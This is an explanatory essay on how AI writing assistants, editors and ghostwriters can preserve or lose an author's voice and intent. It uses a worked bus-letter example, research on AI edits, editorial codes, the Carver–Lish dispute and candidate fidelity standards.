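# Preserving an Author's Voice and Intent in Long AI-Assisted Writing Sessions

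## Voice, intent and the parts of an AI-assisted writing session

An AI writing assistant is a program that helps a person write by responding to written requests, such as to shorten a paragraph or turn notes into a letter. Most are chatbots that run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of writing how to continue a text. Anything longer than an email usually takes several exchanges, and by the thirtieth the document may contain sentences from the writer, sentences from the assistant, and sentences that both have reworked several times. Preserving voice and intent means that the finished text still sounds like its author and makes the points the author meant to make.

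Many people write with AI help. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use its chatbot, ChatGPT. Writing made up 21.4% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in September 2026, down from 34.1% in July 2024, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's data. The category includes editing and critique of text the user supplies, personal messages, translation, summaries and fiction. Practical advice now has a larger share. Because these figures are shares, they don't show whether the number of writing requests fell. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also excludes company accounts, where people presumably do a lot of writing.

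### Voice and intent

Voice is the recurring choices in wording, rhythm, stance and attitude that make a text sound like a particular person. Intent is what the author wants to claim, emphasise, leave out and achieve with readers. Fidelity is how fully an AI-assisted text preserves both.

An edit can preserve an author's intent but lose the voice, or the reverse. Suppose a woman writes to her local paper, "The council botched the new timetable, and everybody on my bus knows it." An assistant might change this to "The council made serious errors in the new timetable, as passengers on my route are well aware." The accusation and the witnesses are the same, so her intent mostly survives, but her voice is lost because "botched" and the blunt ending are gone. The assistant might instead write, "The council botched the new timetable, and half my bus reckons so." That could easily be her own wording,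 but it weakens her letter by turning a fact that everybody on the bus knows into an opinion that half of them hold.

Real AI edits can damage both voice and intent. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes before-and-after passages from student essays about self-driving cars. One student had joked that the technology might sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". Asked to expand the passage, Google's gemini-2.5-flash removed the film reference and wrote about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement". Another student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready", since the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model instructed to correct only the grammar, deleted the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

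That lost "perhaps" also shows where the definitions of voice and intent overlap. Both include stance, which is the position a text takes on a question and how strongly it takes it. Some people hedge by habit, so their hedges are part of how they sound, and each hedge also sets how much they are claiming. An edit that strips the hedges from a cautious writer's text therefore harms both voice and intent. Voice is also only partly measurable. Researchers who identify authors by their habits of language can count word choices and sentence lengths, but attitude is much harder to measure.

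### The ladder of tasks

Writers ask assistants for very different things. In order of rising intervention, an assistant may:

1. Answer a question, such as when the council last changed the bus routes. The writer decides whether any of the answer goes into the text.
2. Criticise the draft, for instance by pointing out that the second paragraph repeats the first. The writer still makes every change.
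3. Proofread: correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, and otherwise leave the sentences alone.
4. Rewrite a passage to make it shorter, clearer, warmer or more formal.
5. Continue the text from the point where the author stopped.
6. Draft the whole text from notes, so that the author supplies the points and the assistant supplies nearly all the wording.

Rewriting covers the widest range of requests. "Tighten this" and "make this sound professional" are both requests to rewrite, but they allow very different amounts of change. Editors divide their work into levels for much the same reason.

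Editing is also one of the most common requests. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. In the experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people wrote stories with an AI tool available. Editing made up 38% of their requests, drafting 30%, opinions and help with the story 14%, and spelling and grammar checks 3%. The mix depends on the task, though, and editing requests were relatively rare in a second, more constrained writing task.

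Some writers stay near the bottom of the ladder by choice. Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 people a chatbot to use however they liked while writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 12 of them declined to let it generate any of the essay. Other writers move up and down the ladder within a single piece. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, includes many who wrote their own text, asked ChatGPT to rewrite it, and pasted the new version over the old. Their finished essays are mostly in ChatGPT's wording, so someone who saw only the final version could easily think ChatGPT had written it from the assignment alone.

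The ladder orders tasks by how much of the wording comes from the assistant, not by how much the author minds. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, reviewed 109 papers on AI writing tools and interviewed 15 writers. They used an older model of writing that separates planning, translating (turning ideas into prose), reviewing, and monitoring (deciding when to switch among the other three). Writers who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while creative writers and others who care most about form wanted to control the translating and reviewing. An academic might therefore resent an argument that entered the draft through the assistant's criticism more than a complete rewrite of a paragraph, and a novelist might feel the opposite.

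### One turn of a session

A session is all the exchanges between a writer and an assistant about one piece of writing. A turn is one message from the writer and the assistant's reply. Suppose the woman with the bus letter begins her fifth turn by typing, "Make the second paragraph less angry."

The model receives far more than those six words. It works from a context window, the text it can use when writing its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, lists what counts toward the window: the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from whoever runs the assistant), every message so far, any documents, and the reply itself. In her case that means the original letter, any older letters she pasted in as samples of her style, her four earlier requests and the four replies. In a plain chat, the current draft has no special place in the window. It is one of several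 similar texts, including versions she has already rejected.

Writing a letter rarely fills a model's context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, enough for several novels, but a book that goes through many rounds of revision can still fill one. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect called "context rot".

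The model then produces its reply one token at a time. Given everything in the window, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, and adds it to the end. The model then computes again with that token included. Her instructions and samples affect the reply by shifting these probabilities. If the window holds three letters in which she calls things "botched", that word becomes more likely, but the model's training may still make other words more likely.

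What reaches the document depends on the software. In a plain chat, the writer copies as much of the reply as she wants into the document. Other tools work inside the document. Anthropic describes a version of Claude for Microsoft Word that edits only the passage the user has selected. It can also enter its edits as tracked changes, which show the old text as a deletion and the new text as an insertion, so the writer can review each edit before accepting it. Either way, the reply joins the conversation and becomes part of the model's input for the sixth turn.

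### Regeneration and compaction

A chatbot that can only send a reply cannot edit a paragraph in place, because the model adds tokens to the end of its context window and cannot alter what is already there. To replace one word that the writer finds too angry, it has to write the whole paragraph again. The rest of the paragraph stays the same only if the model copies it exactly, and the model may replace words the writer was happy with. A find-and-replace command avoids this risk because it leaves the rest of the paragraph alone.

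Furze (2024) complained in *Hands on with ChatGPT Canvas* that ChatGPT had to rewrite an entire text to edit it. Canvas, which OpenAI had released that month, partly addressed this by putting the document in a window beside the chat, where the user could highlight a section. But OpenAI (2024) explains in *Introducing canvas* that it trained the model to make targeted edits when the user selected text and to favour rewrites otherwise. When a writer selected nothing, rewriting was therefore a design choice as well as a technical limitation, at least in that first version.

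Software can avoid having the model regenerate the whole text for each edit. The model writes a short instruction specifying the old words and their replacement, and an ordinary program makes the change without altering anything else. Limiting the edit to a selection also helps, though the model may still regenerate every word in the selection.

A long enough session overruns even a large context window. Some chat programs, including Anthropic's, can then drop the oldest text on a "first in, first out" basis. In a writing session that may well be the worst text to lose, since people tend to begin with their instructions, their samples and their untouched first draft. The alternative is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that the session can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version for developers in which Claude writes the summary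 and the latest turns can stay word for word. Developers can also supply their own summarising instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. OpenAI offers developers a version that carries "key prior state" forward in an encrypted item, so people cannot read it to check what survived.

A good summary may lose few facts or decisions, but voice is harder to preserve because it depends on exact wording, which a summary mostly replaces with description. For example, "The author is blunt and rather funny about the council" is a fair summary of the bus letter, but a model given only that sentence has no examples of the bluntness or the jokes to work from.

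### Embeddings, preference training and reward models

Research on all this leans on a few technical ideas. One is the text embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that stands for a passage. A separate model computes the list in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the list works like a set of coordinates. To compare two passages, researchers commonly take the cosine similarity of their embeddings $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

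$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to plot each student essay as a point before and after revision, then compared how far and in what direction different editors had moved it. A high similarity is weak evidence that an edit kept the author's meaning, because an embedding combines topic, wording and claim. "The council botched the timetable" and "the council did not botch the timetable" can score as very similar.

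The other ideas concern how training shapes a model's writing. After its first training, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on human preferences. People pick the better of two replies to the same request, many thousands of times, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reply they picked.

People cannot judge every reply, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score $r$. They fit the scores to the choices people made, typically with this formula for the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

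$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%. The assistant then generates large numbers of replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The people who make these choices usually did not write the texts themselves. Someone comparing two versions of the bus letter can tell which one reads more smoothly, but cannot tell which one sounds like the woman who wrote it unless the developers also provide samples of her writing. Sometimes the training data comes from another model instead of from people. OpenAI trained canvas's editing behaviour partly on outputs from its o1-preview model, and reported that it did so without relying on human-generated data.

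## What editors and ghostwriters owe the author

Editors also change sentences they did not write, often for authors they have never met. Their professional bodies have set out what an editor may change and when the editor should ask first. Two of the fullest accounts are CIEP's *Membership Codes* (2024), which bind members of Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading, and Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024), which describe what clients can expect of a competent Canadian editor.

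Editors Canada expects editors to maintain "a consistent voice, tone and register without altering the intended meaning". When they improve a passage, they should "change only what is required". CIEP members must recognise authors' moral rights, which in British law include the right to object to treatment that distorts their work. Members must also try to stay within the level of editing they agreed with the client, and can face a formal complaint if they don't.

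These documents are good evidence of what the trade expects but much weaker evidence of what editors do. Malcolm Keating, a philosopher and copyeditor, writes in *Copyediting and Philosophy, Part 1* (APA Blog, 2026) that academics commonly complain about copyeditors who make unnecessary changes or introduce errors.

Editors also have duties to people other than the author. Editors Canada describes a balance between the interests of the client and, ultimately, those of the audience. Center for Engaged Learning's *How the Sausage Gets Made* adds the publisher's standards. These duties can conflict. The same Canadian standards that protect voice also call for stylistic editors to cut wordiness, eliminate clichés and replace negative constructions with affirmative ones. Applying all of these rules to every text would make authors sound more alike, so editors have to judge which rules suit the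 text.

### Levels of edit

How much an editor may change depends on the job, so editors and clients try to agree on the level of editing before work starts. Different organisations define these levels differently. The Chicago Manual of Style, the standard guide in American book publishing, divides copyediting into mechanical and substantive editing. According to Keating's summary of the 18th edition, mechanical editing covers spelling, grammar, punctuation and house style, while substantive editing may restructure a sentence or replace a badly chosen word.

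*The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a widely used textbook by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz, divides copyediting into light, medium and heavy levels. The levels differ most clearly in how the editor treats a long-winded passage. According to *Olvasószerkesztés szintjei*, a summary from Hungary's national library (OSZK), an editor doing a light copyedit points out the passage but doesn't change it. In a medium copyedit the editor also suggests a revision, and in a heavy one the editor rewrites the passage.

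CIEP is stricter about rewriting. At its lightest level of editing, the client accepts most of the text as it stands. The middle level allows "rephrasing as necessary rather than rewriting". Only the heaviest level includes rewriting, and by then the publisher and the author have agreed that the text needs it. CIEP assumes that this author mainly provides information and may not be an experienced writer. Editors Canada leaves rewriting out of its standards and lists it as a related skill, along with indexing and fact checking. By either measure, many of the editing requests that people make to AI assistants are requests for rewriting.

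Even an editor who keeps to the agreed level can get the meaning wrong. Devan Jensen adapted a training exercise from Einsohn in which editors do a light, a medium and a heavy edit of a clumsy passage about proofreading. One example in the passage of the trouble missed errors can cause is "the wrong numbers for ordering merchandise". In the answer key, the light edit keeps those words and asks the author whether "incorrect catalog numbers" would be clearer. The medium edit makes that change without asking. The heavy edit has "incorrect phone numbers", which is a different mistake. It also drops the phrase "in my personal experience", so one person's finding becomes a statement about what usually happens. Jensen's own rule for heavy editing is to send the author any revision that may affect the argument.

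### One paragraph, edited four ways

Suppose the woman with the bus letter from the previous section sends her newspaper this paragraph:

> The council botched the new timetable, and everybody on my bus knows it. The 14 use to come every ten minutes. Now its every twenty five, if it comes at all, and last Tuesday, it didn't. I stood there with my neighbour and her daughter, and she was in tears because she'd missed her hospital appointment. Perhaps somebody at the Town Hall thought nobody would notice. Well, we noticed. Give us our bus back.

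**Proofread.** In publishing, a proofreader works on pages after layout and checks them against the edited copy. Most people use the word more loosely, for correcting plain errors. Either way, the proofreader may touch only what is wrong:

> The council botched the new timetable, and everybody on my bus knows it. The 14 used to come every ten minutes. Now it's every twenty-five, if it comes at all, and last Tuesday it didn't. I stood there with my neighbour and her daughter, and she was in tears because she'd missed her hospital appointment. Perhaps somebody at the Town Hall thought nobody would notice. Well, we noticed. Give us our bus back.

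The four corrections are "used", "it's", a hyphen and a stray comma. The proofreader may notice that "she" could refer to either woman, but should flag the ambiguity and leave the sentence as it is.

**Copyedited.** A copyeditor also makes the text consistent with the paper's style, which here means numerals from 10 upwards and a lower-case town hall:

> The council botched the new timetable, and everybody on my bus knows it. The number 14 used to come every 10 minutes. Now it's every 25, if it comes at all, and last Tuesday it didn't. I stood there with my neighbour and her daughter, and she was in tears because she'd missed her hospital appointment. Perhaps somebody at the town hall thought nobody would notice. Well, we noticed. Give us our bus back.

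The copyeditor sends this version to the author with two questions, rather than guessing at answers only the author knows. The first is whether the neighbour or the daughter missed the appointment. The second is what date "last Tuesday" was, since the letter may not appear for a fortnight.

**Line-edited.** A line editor works on style, sentence by sentence. The author has replied that it was the daughter, and that the date was 3 March:

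> The council botched the new timetable, and everybody on my bus knows it. The number 14 used to come every 10 minutes. Now it's every 25, if it comes at all, and on 3 March it didn't. I stood there with my neighbour and her daughter, who was in tears over the hospital appointment she'd missed. Perhaps somebody at the town hall thought nobody would notice. We noticed. Give us our bus back.

The line editor has rebuilt the ambiguous sentence and cut "Well" before "we noticed". Rebuilding the sentence helps the reader and takes nothing away from the author. Cutting "Well" is a matter of taste. "We noticed" is crisper, but "Well, we noticed" may be exactly how she talks, and she would be entitled to ask for it back.

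**Overwritten.** This version goes beyond anything she asked for:

> The council's new timetable has created serious difficulties for passengers across the area. Where the number 14 once offered a reliable service every 10 minutes, residents now face waits of 25 minutes or more, with some buses failing to arrive at all. Behind these figures lie real human stories: on 3 March, one young patient wept after missing a vital hospital appointment. It is time for the council to listen to its community and restore the service we deserve.

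Her voice is gone, along with "botched", the witnesses on the bus and the sarcastic "perhaps". The new text also contains claims she didn't make. She wrote about one missing bus on one route, which became "some buses" and "across the area". The daughter is now young and the appointment vital, though nobody told the editor either of those things. Even at CIEP's heaviest level, which permits rewriting, a careful editor would have to check each of these additions with her.

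### Queries, style sheets and the author's last word

The copyeditor's two questions about the bus letter are author queries. Tomlinson (2024), in *What are queries, and how should an author respond?*, gives real examples. A copyeditor asks whether "mute" should be "moot", and points out that an author who promised six variables has explained only five. A proofreader reads that proposals to make divorce easier "would also not be concerning to the New Right" and asks, "Why the 'not'?" Deleting the word on a hunch would reverse the claim, and the author might have meant it as written.

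Not every change needs a query. Tomlinson expects copyeditors to correct small, uncontentious slips themselves, and Editors Canada tells editors to keep queries to a minimum. When another editor worked on Einsohn's own handbook, the queries took her a lot of time to read and often turned out not to matter much, according to Markowitz's (2000) notes on a talk Einsohn gave, *Amy Einsohn and the Making of The Copyeditor's Handbook*. But Einsohn also realised how easily an editor can misread an author, which is an argument for asking more. When a sentence's grammar clashes with its apparent meaning, Keating revises it and adds a comment asking the author to check.

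A style sheet saves some of this asking. It is the editor's running record of decisions about one text. Goforth (2020), in *Academic book publishing*, gives examples such as "OK" instead of "okay" and spelling out numbers under 100. The copyeditor passes the sheet to the proofreader, who can then see that an odd-looking choice was deliberate. This can protect voice as well as consistency. Einsohn and Schwartz let copyeditors accept departures from house style if the author makes them consistently, and once "gonna" is on the sheet, nobody further down the line should turn it into "going to". (The same device can help with an AI assistant, as a later section explains.)

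Goforth tells authors to expect every edit to show as a tracked change in the Word file, so that nothing in the published text surprises them. In practice, editors make some edits without tracking them, and the Chicago Manual of Style's *Manuscript Preparation, Manuscript Editing, and Proofreading* has an entry on these "silent changes". CIEP members must leave the client's original file intact and work on a renamed copy, so the author can always go back to the original. Editors Canada says editors should ensure that nobody has accidentally changed material approved at an earlier stage, which matters more the longer a job runs.

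An author who dislikes a change on paper traditionally writes "stet", Latin for "let it stand", in the margin beside the words to restore. On screen, the author rejects the tracked change. Good editors expect some rejections, and a copy chief at Penguin Random House would be unhappy with an author who accepted every suggestion. The Chicago Manual of Style's editors were asked online about a military historian who wanted numerals for all army units, and they saw little point in fighting a strong preference that is "reasonable and harmless".

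Experienced editors also warn each other about the pleasure of correcting things. CMOS Shop Talk (2017), a blog from the editors of *The Chicago Manual of Style*, compares an editor eager to find the next error to a lab mouse waiting for its next reward, and says that some things that look wrong should stay. Carol Saller, who answered the manual's online questions for years, told UChicago News in *An editor takes the fear out of The Chicago Manual of Style* that most editors start out clinging to a "little bag of rules" and later see how the rules get in the way.

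An author who writes "stet" to reject an edit doesn't always have the final say. CIEP's *Code of Practice*, an earlier web version of its rules, gives the final decision to the client, who is often a publisher. A newspaper can usually cut a reader's letter without consulting the reader, while a book author normally reviews the edited manuscript and relies on the contract if there is a dispute. When a writer hires the editor directly, the writer is the client and has the final decision.

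### Ghostwriting

A ghostwriter writes a text that will appear under someone else's name and, unlike an editor, may have no draft by that person to work from. The ghostwriter must then learn the client's voice from other sources, usually long recorded interviews and any letters, speeches or articles the client has written. Recordings are valuable because they keep the client's actual words, including the digressions. But hardly anyone wants a book that reads like a transcript, so the ghostwriter has to work out how the client would sound on the page.

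J. R. Moehringer described ghostwriting in *Notes from Prince Harry's Ghostwriter*, a 2023 New Yorker essay. He had already ghostwritten memoirs for the tennis player Andre Agassi and for Nike co-founder Phil Knight. For Agassi's book, he moved to Las Vegas, where they taped their conversations. He worked with Harry largely over video calls and also stayed in the guest house at Harry's home in California.

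The essay opens with the two men shouting at each other over one line. During a military exercise, soldiers playing terrorists had captured Harry and abused him, and one of them had insulted his late mother. Harry wanted the scene to end with the retort he had made. Moehringer thought it weakened the scene and had been cutting it for months, while Harry kept asking for it back. When Moehringer asked why it mattered, Harry explained that people had belittled his intelligence all his life, and that the line proved he had kept his wits under pressure. Moehringer still said no. He argued that a memoir is a story drawn from a life for its readers, not a way to show how well its subject did, and Harry gave way.

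Formally, Harry decided what the book would say. Moehringer recalls reminding himself, as he had many times in his career, that it was not his book. Ghostwriting contracts normally give the client approval of the text, and clients usually read drafts by chapter or section. Yet the published scene follows Moehringer's judgement rather than what Harry had wanted for months. It can still easily be defended as Harry's own choice, because he knew exactly which line was missing, had heard the reason and could have insisted on including it. Approval means much less when a client only skims 300 pages and says they look fine.

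Ghostwriters also owe their clients secrecy, though how much depends on the contract. Many sign agreements that forbid them to reveal what they heard or even that they did the work. CIEP members have a similar duty to keep confidential anything they learn from a client or an unpublished text. How ghostwriters are credited also varies. Agassi wrote in his acknowledgements that he had asked Moehringer to put his name on the book, but that Moehringer felt only one name belonged on the cover. Harry thanked Moehringer in print as a collaborator and sometime sparring partner.

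### Raymond Carver and Gordon Lish

The best-known dispute over how far an editor may go concerns the American short-story writer Raymond Carver. Gordon Lish, his editor at Knopf, had championed his work for years. In 1980 Lish edited the stories that became *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* (1981). William Stull and Maureen Carroll later restored Carver's manuscript and published it as *Beginners* (2009). They found that Lish had cut more than half the words over two rounds of editing. He also changed titles and endings.

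Carver's editor, Gordon Lish, cut the story "A Small, Good Thing" by 78%. In Carver's version, a car hits a boy on his birthday. While the boy lies in hospital, the baker who made his cake keeps phoning his parents because nobody has collected it. The boy dies, the parents confront the baker, and he apologises and feeds them warm rolls until morning. Lish called the story "The Bath" and ended it with the phone ringing while the boy is still in hospital. Carver had written about grief and consolation, but Lish's version offers dread and no comfort, so the cut changed the story's purpose as well as its voice.

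Carver had invited heavy editing, telling Lish in the spring of 1980 not to worry about taking a pencil to the stories if he could improve them. But on 8 July, after a night spent with the second edited version, he wrote to Lish begging him to stop production. Carver, a recovering alcoholic, said the stories were connected to his return to health and that he feared he might never write another if the book came out in this form. He also worried about friends who had read the originals. Within a week he was writing warmly about the book's publication, and it appeared largely as Lish had cut it.

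Lish has a reasonable case. Carver had given him wide permission and eventually let the book go ahead. It made Carver famous, and many readers think some of the cut stories are better than the originals. Lish told The Paris Review in 2015 that without his revisions Carver would not have had the attention he got. Carver's later choices also support Lish. By the time of his selected stories, *Where I'm Calling From* (1988), Carver had the standing to restore anything he liked. He put back a longer "A Small, Good Thing", but kept the cut version of the title story from the 1981 book.

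The long version of "A Small, Good Thing" won first prize in the O. Henry Awards in 1983, so not every story needed Lish's cuts to succeed. More importantly, "The Bath" could be the better story and still not be the one Carver meant to tell. Critics praised Carver for a minimalist style that was partly Lish's, and Carver disliked being called a minimalist. When he gave general permission in the spring, he hadn't yet seen the particular cuts, so his permission could not have covered them.

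### Which intention counts?

Scholars who prepare editions of dead authors have argued for decades over which version to print when a work survives as a manuscript, a first edition that a publisher altered, and a later edition with changes of uncertain origin.

In "The Rationale of Copy-Text" (1950), W. W. Greg separated "substantives", the wording that carries the author's meaning, from "accidentals" such as spelling and punctuation. Early printers tried to reproduce an author's words but spelled and punctuated as they pleased, so each reprinting took the accidentals further from the manuscript, even if the author had improved some of the words. Greg proposed that editors take the accidentals from the earliest good text and adopt a later change of wording where the author probably made it.

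Greg was mainly concerned with Shakespeare's period. Fredson Bowers applied the method to nineteenth-century American novelists and said explicitly that its aim was to recover the text the author finally intended, without the publisher's interference. He therefore preferred the punctuation in a surviving Nathaniel Hawthorne manuscript to the printer's, even though Hawthorne had seen proofs.

G. Thomas Tanselle refined the idea in "The Editorial Problem of Final Authorial Intention" (1976). An author who lets a publisher's change stand may have wanted it, or may only have put up with it because of money, tiredness or deference. Tanselle distinguished horizontal revision, which improves a work as the author already conceives it, from vertical revision, which changes its purpose or character and so makes a different work. The bus passenger revises horizontally if she swaps "botched" for "bungled",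 and vertically if she turns her complaint into a joke. After a vertical revision, the later text does not simply replace the earlier one.

In *A Critique of Modern Textual Criticism* (1983), Jerome McGann rejected the goal of recovering an author's text free of other people's changes. He argued that authors write for publication and work with publishers, editors and printers, whose contributions belong to the work. An editor who removes those contributions reconstructs a solitary author who may never have existed. McGann edited Byron, who left much of his punctuation to other people. A text restored to Byron's own punctuation might be further from what he wanted than the one his publisher printed.

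An editor who followed Tanselle would probably treat Carver's change of heart in July 1980 as acquiescence and print the manuscript. One who followed McGann would take the 1981 collection seriously as the work of two men. Neither approach neatly fits the 1988 selection, in which Carver undid some of Lish's work and kept the rest. McGann gives a better account of how books are made, and he is surely right that some authors want and expect help. But his theory offers a living author little protection, since almost any change that reaches print can count as part of the social history of the text. Tanselle's distinction between wanting a change and putting up with it is more useful for judging an edit, though it is hard to apply because both can look the same on the page.

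### What the professions now say about AI

In *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers*, published in May 2026, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns that undisclosed AI-generated text may put a writer in breach of contract, because many book contracts require the author to guarantee that the work is original. The Guild discusses research, use as a sounding board and fine-tuning a model on one's own writing as background uses, provided they don't compromise the author's voice and thinking. It was blunter in a version of its advice circulating in 2025, which told writers that AI-generated text was "not your voice", even if the model had trained on their own work (Authors Guild, 2025).

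The Guild also certifies books written by people. According to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025), an author can use AI for spell-checking or research and still qualify, but the literary expression has to come from a human mind. The rule concerns only where the words came from, so a book could qualify even after a human editor had changed it as drastically as Lish would have.

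For ghostwriters, the main document is Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026), which a working group of writers and editors drew up for the New York agency. It centres on a checklist of AI uses for writers to disclose to their clients, ordered roughly from least to most likely to raise objections. Transcribing interviews and checking grammar come near the start, brainstorming with AI as a "thought partner" in the middle, and drafting near the end. The working group seems to have assumed that clients object more to using AI's wording than to using its ideas, which may be wrong for some clients. The academics whom Reza and colleagues interviewed cared most about owning the planning.

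Gotham Ghostwriters also warns writers that confidential material they upload to a public chatbot may end up in a model's training data. AI transcripts contain errors, so writers should check quotations against the original recording. Clients also have a duty to tell the ghostwriter if AI produced any of the source material they hand over. The guidelines justify this by the risk of factual errors, plagiarism and copyright problems, but disclosure also matters for voice. A ghostwriter who studies a client's old articles to learn the voice will learn the wrong one if a chatbot wrote them. The guidelines don't cover how to learn a voice or how a client should approve a draft.

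The profession is divided over AI. In the 2025 survey behind Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession*, AI users reported greater productivity and higher incomes, while non-users were deeply pessimistic about the future of their work.

Editors already receive AI-assisted manuscripts. Daniels (2026), in *An Editor on Generative AI*, reports a growing number of editing requests over eighteen months from people who use generative AI for creative writing. Bernoff (2026), who helped write the Gotham guidelines, says in *10 painful truths about your AI-assisted book manuscript* that around 90% of the book projects he now works on are AI-assisted. He bases this on his own experience with clients he describes as busy and tech-savvy, so the figure may be far from typical. He also relies partly on a detection program that he acknowledges sometimes flags human writing.

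Bernoff finds manuscripts containing AI-generated text smooth, clichéd and repetitive, with the same argument repeated in several chapters. He thinks the author's voice suffers. He says that he and many other editors charge 50% extra for AI-generated text, mainly because its intended meaning is harder to work out. Editors normally infer what an author means from the author's choice of words, but here the author may not have chosen them. Bernoff used to quote for just rewording such passages, but found that they often didn't reflect what the author originally thought. His remedy is to interview the author and rewrite the text from the answers, as a ghostwriter would.

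## What fidelity could mean for an assistant

Lish could say that he had served Carver by making the stories better, and Carver could answer that they were no longer the stories he had written. The two men were using different standards of fidelity and had never settled on one. Developers of an AI assistant have to choose, because they need something to train and test it against. At least four standards are plausible:

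- The text keeps the author's measurable habits of language.
- Readers form the same picture of the author and of what the author claims.
- The author endorses the result.
- The text is what the author would have written with more time or skill.

On small edits they mostly agree. Changing "use to" to "used to" in the bus letter passes all four. Larger edits pull them apart.

### Measurable habits

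A person's idiolect, or measurable habits of language, includes many choices that hardly anyone makes on purpose, such as how often she writes "but" or how much her sentences vary in length. A program can measure these after every turn without involving the author or a reader, so this standard takes the least effort to apply. It can also catch gradual losses of these habits that a tired author would miss.

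To show that an assistant meets it, a tester would compare the edited text with a baseline sample, meaning text the author wrote without AI. The two needn't match exactly, because people vary from one piece to the next, but the edited text should fall within the author's usual range. One way to check is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

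Here $\mathbf{x}$ contains the measurements of the edited text, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the author's averages, and $\Sigma$ how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. With only one measurement, the distance is the gap between the text and the author's average, divided by her standard deviation. If the woman's letters average 12 words a sentence with a standard deviation of 3, the distance to a version averaging 18 is 2. For a more regular writer with the same average and a standard deviation of 1, it would be 6.

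Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, used this distance to check their models of style, then studied how those styles change when software paraphrases a text. They trained classifiers to tell apart seven sources: six language models, and human writers grouped as one source. The best classifier scored 0.77 on the original texts, where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.33 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT and to 0.29 after two more. Because the experiment grouped all the human writers together, it can't show how well an individual's habits survive, and the ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date. But it does show that a text can lose much of its measurable style in a single paraphrase while its content changes much less.

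This standard also gives the wrong answer when a text keeps the style but loses the meaning. Adding "not" to the first sentence of the bus letter, for example, would keep nearly all the woman's habits but reverse her claim. The standard counts mistakes as habits too, so if she always writes "its" for "it's", proofreading moves the letter further from her baseline.

### The reader's picture

Sarcasm and warmth are hard to count, but readers pick them up easily. The woman wrote her letter to make councillors and neighbours think that the council is to blame, that she is sure of it, and that she isn't someone to fob off. If the edited letter still makes them think all that, it's hard to see what she has lost. This standard also covers voice and intent together, which is useful because they overlap so much.

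Preserving what readers understand from a draft goes wrong when the draft itself misleads them. Half the readers of the bus letter may think that the neighbour missed the hospital appointment, when it was her daughter, and such an edit would preserve that mistake. Readers also differ in what they notice. The woman's sister might notice at once that "Well, we noticed" had become "We noticed", while a councillor who has never met her would not.

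A fair test would give the original to one group of readers and the edited version to another, without telling either group about the edit. Some of the readers should know the author. Each reader would say what the letter claims, how sure the writer seems, and what sort of person she is. Two groups reading the same original would also disagree somewhat, so the tester needs to measure that disagreement first and then check whether the edit adds to it.

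### The author's endorsement

It is her letter, and she will have to defend it if the council replies. She also knows things nobody else can tell from the page, such as whether her "perhaps" is sarcastic. Ghostwriters rely on the same kind of judgment when they send a client chapters to approve.

But a client who only skims a text can approve almost anything. If the woman glanced at the overwritten version of her letter, thought it sounded professional and sent it, this standard would count the letter as faithful, invented claims and all. (A later section covers how often authors miss such changes.)

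A click on "accept" is therefore weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if she had seen every change marked, could restore her own words with no effort, and still preferred the new version a week later. She should also be able to say what the letter claims without looking at it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, proposes a similar test for reliance on AI in general, under which the acceptable kinds are those a person "would endorse on reflection".

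### With more time or skill

Most drafts are not their authors' best work. If the woman had waited a day before sending her letter, she might have fixed the apostrophe, noticed the unclear "she" and looked up the date of the missing bus. An edit that does these things for her is faithful to the letter she was trying to write. This standard best explains why people want editors, and it's probably close to what many of them mean by "improve this".

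After a night's sleep, though, she might also have calmed down and written a milder letter, or none at all. An assistant that gave her the milder letter would meet the standard, but it would also overrule her. Extra skill raises the same problem, because with enough of it she would write like a newspaper columnist and might lose her bluntness. Lish could have used this standard to defend almost any cut.

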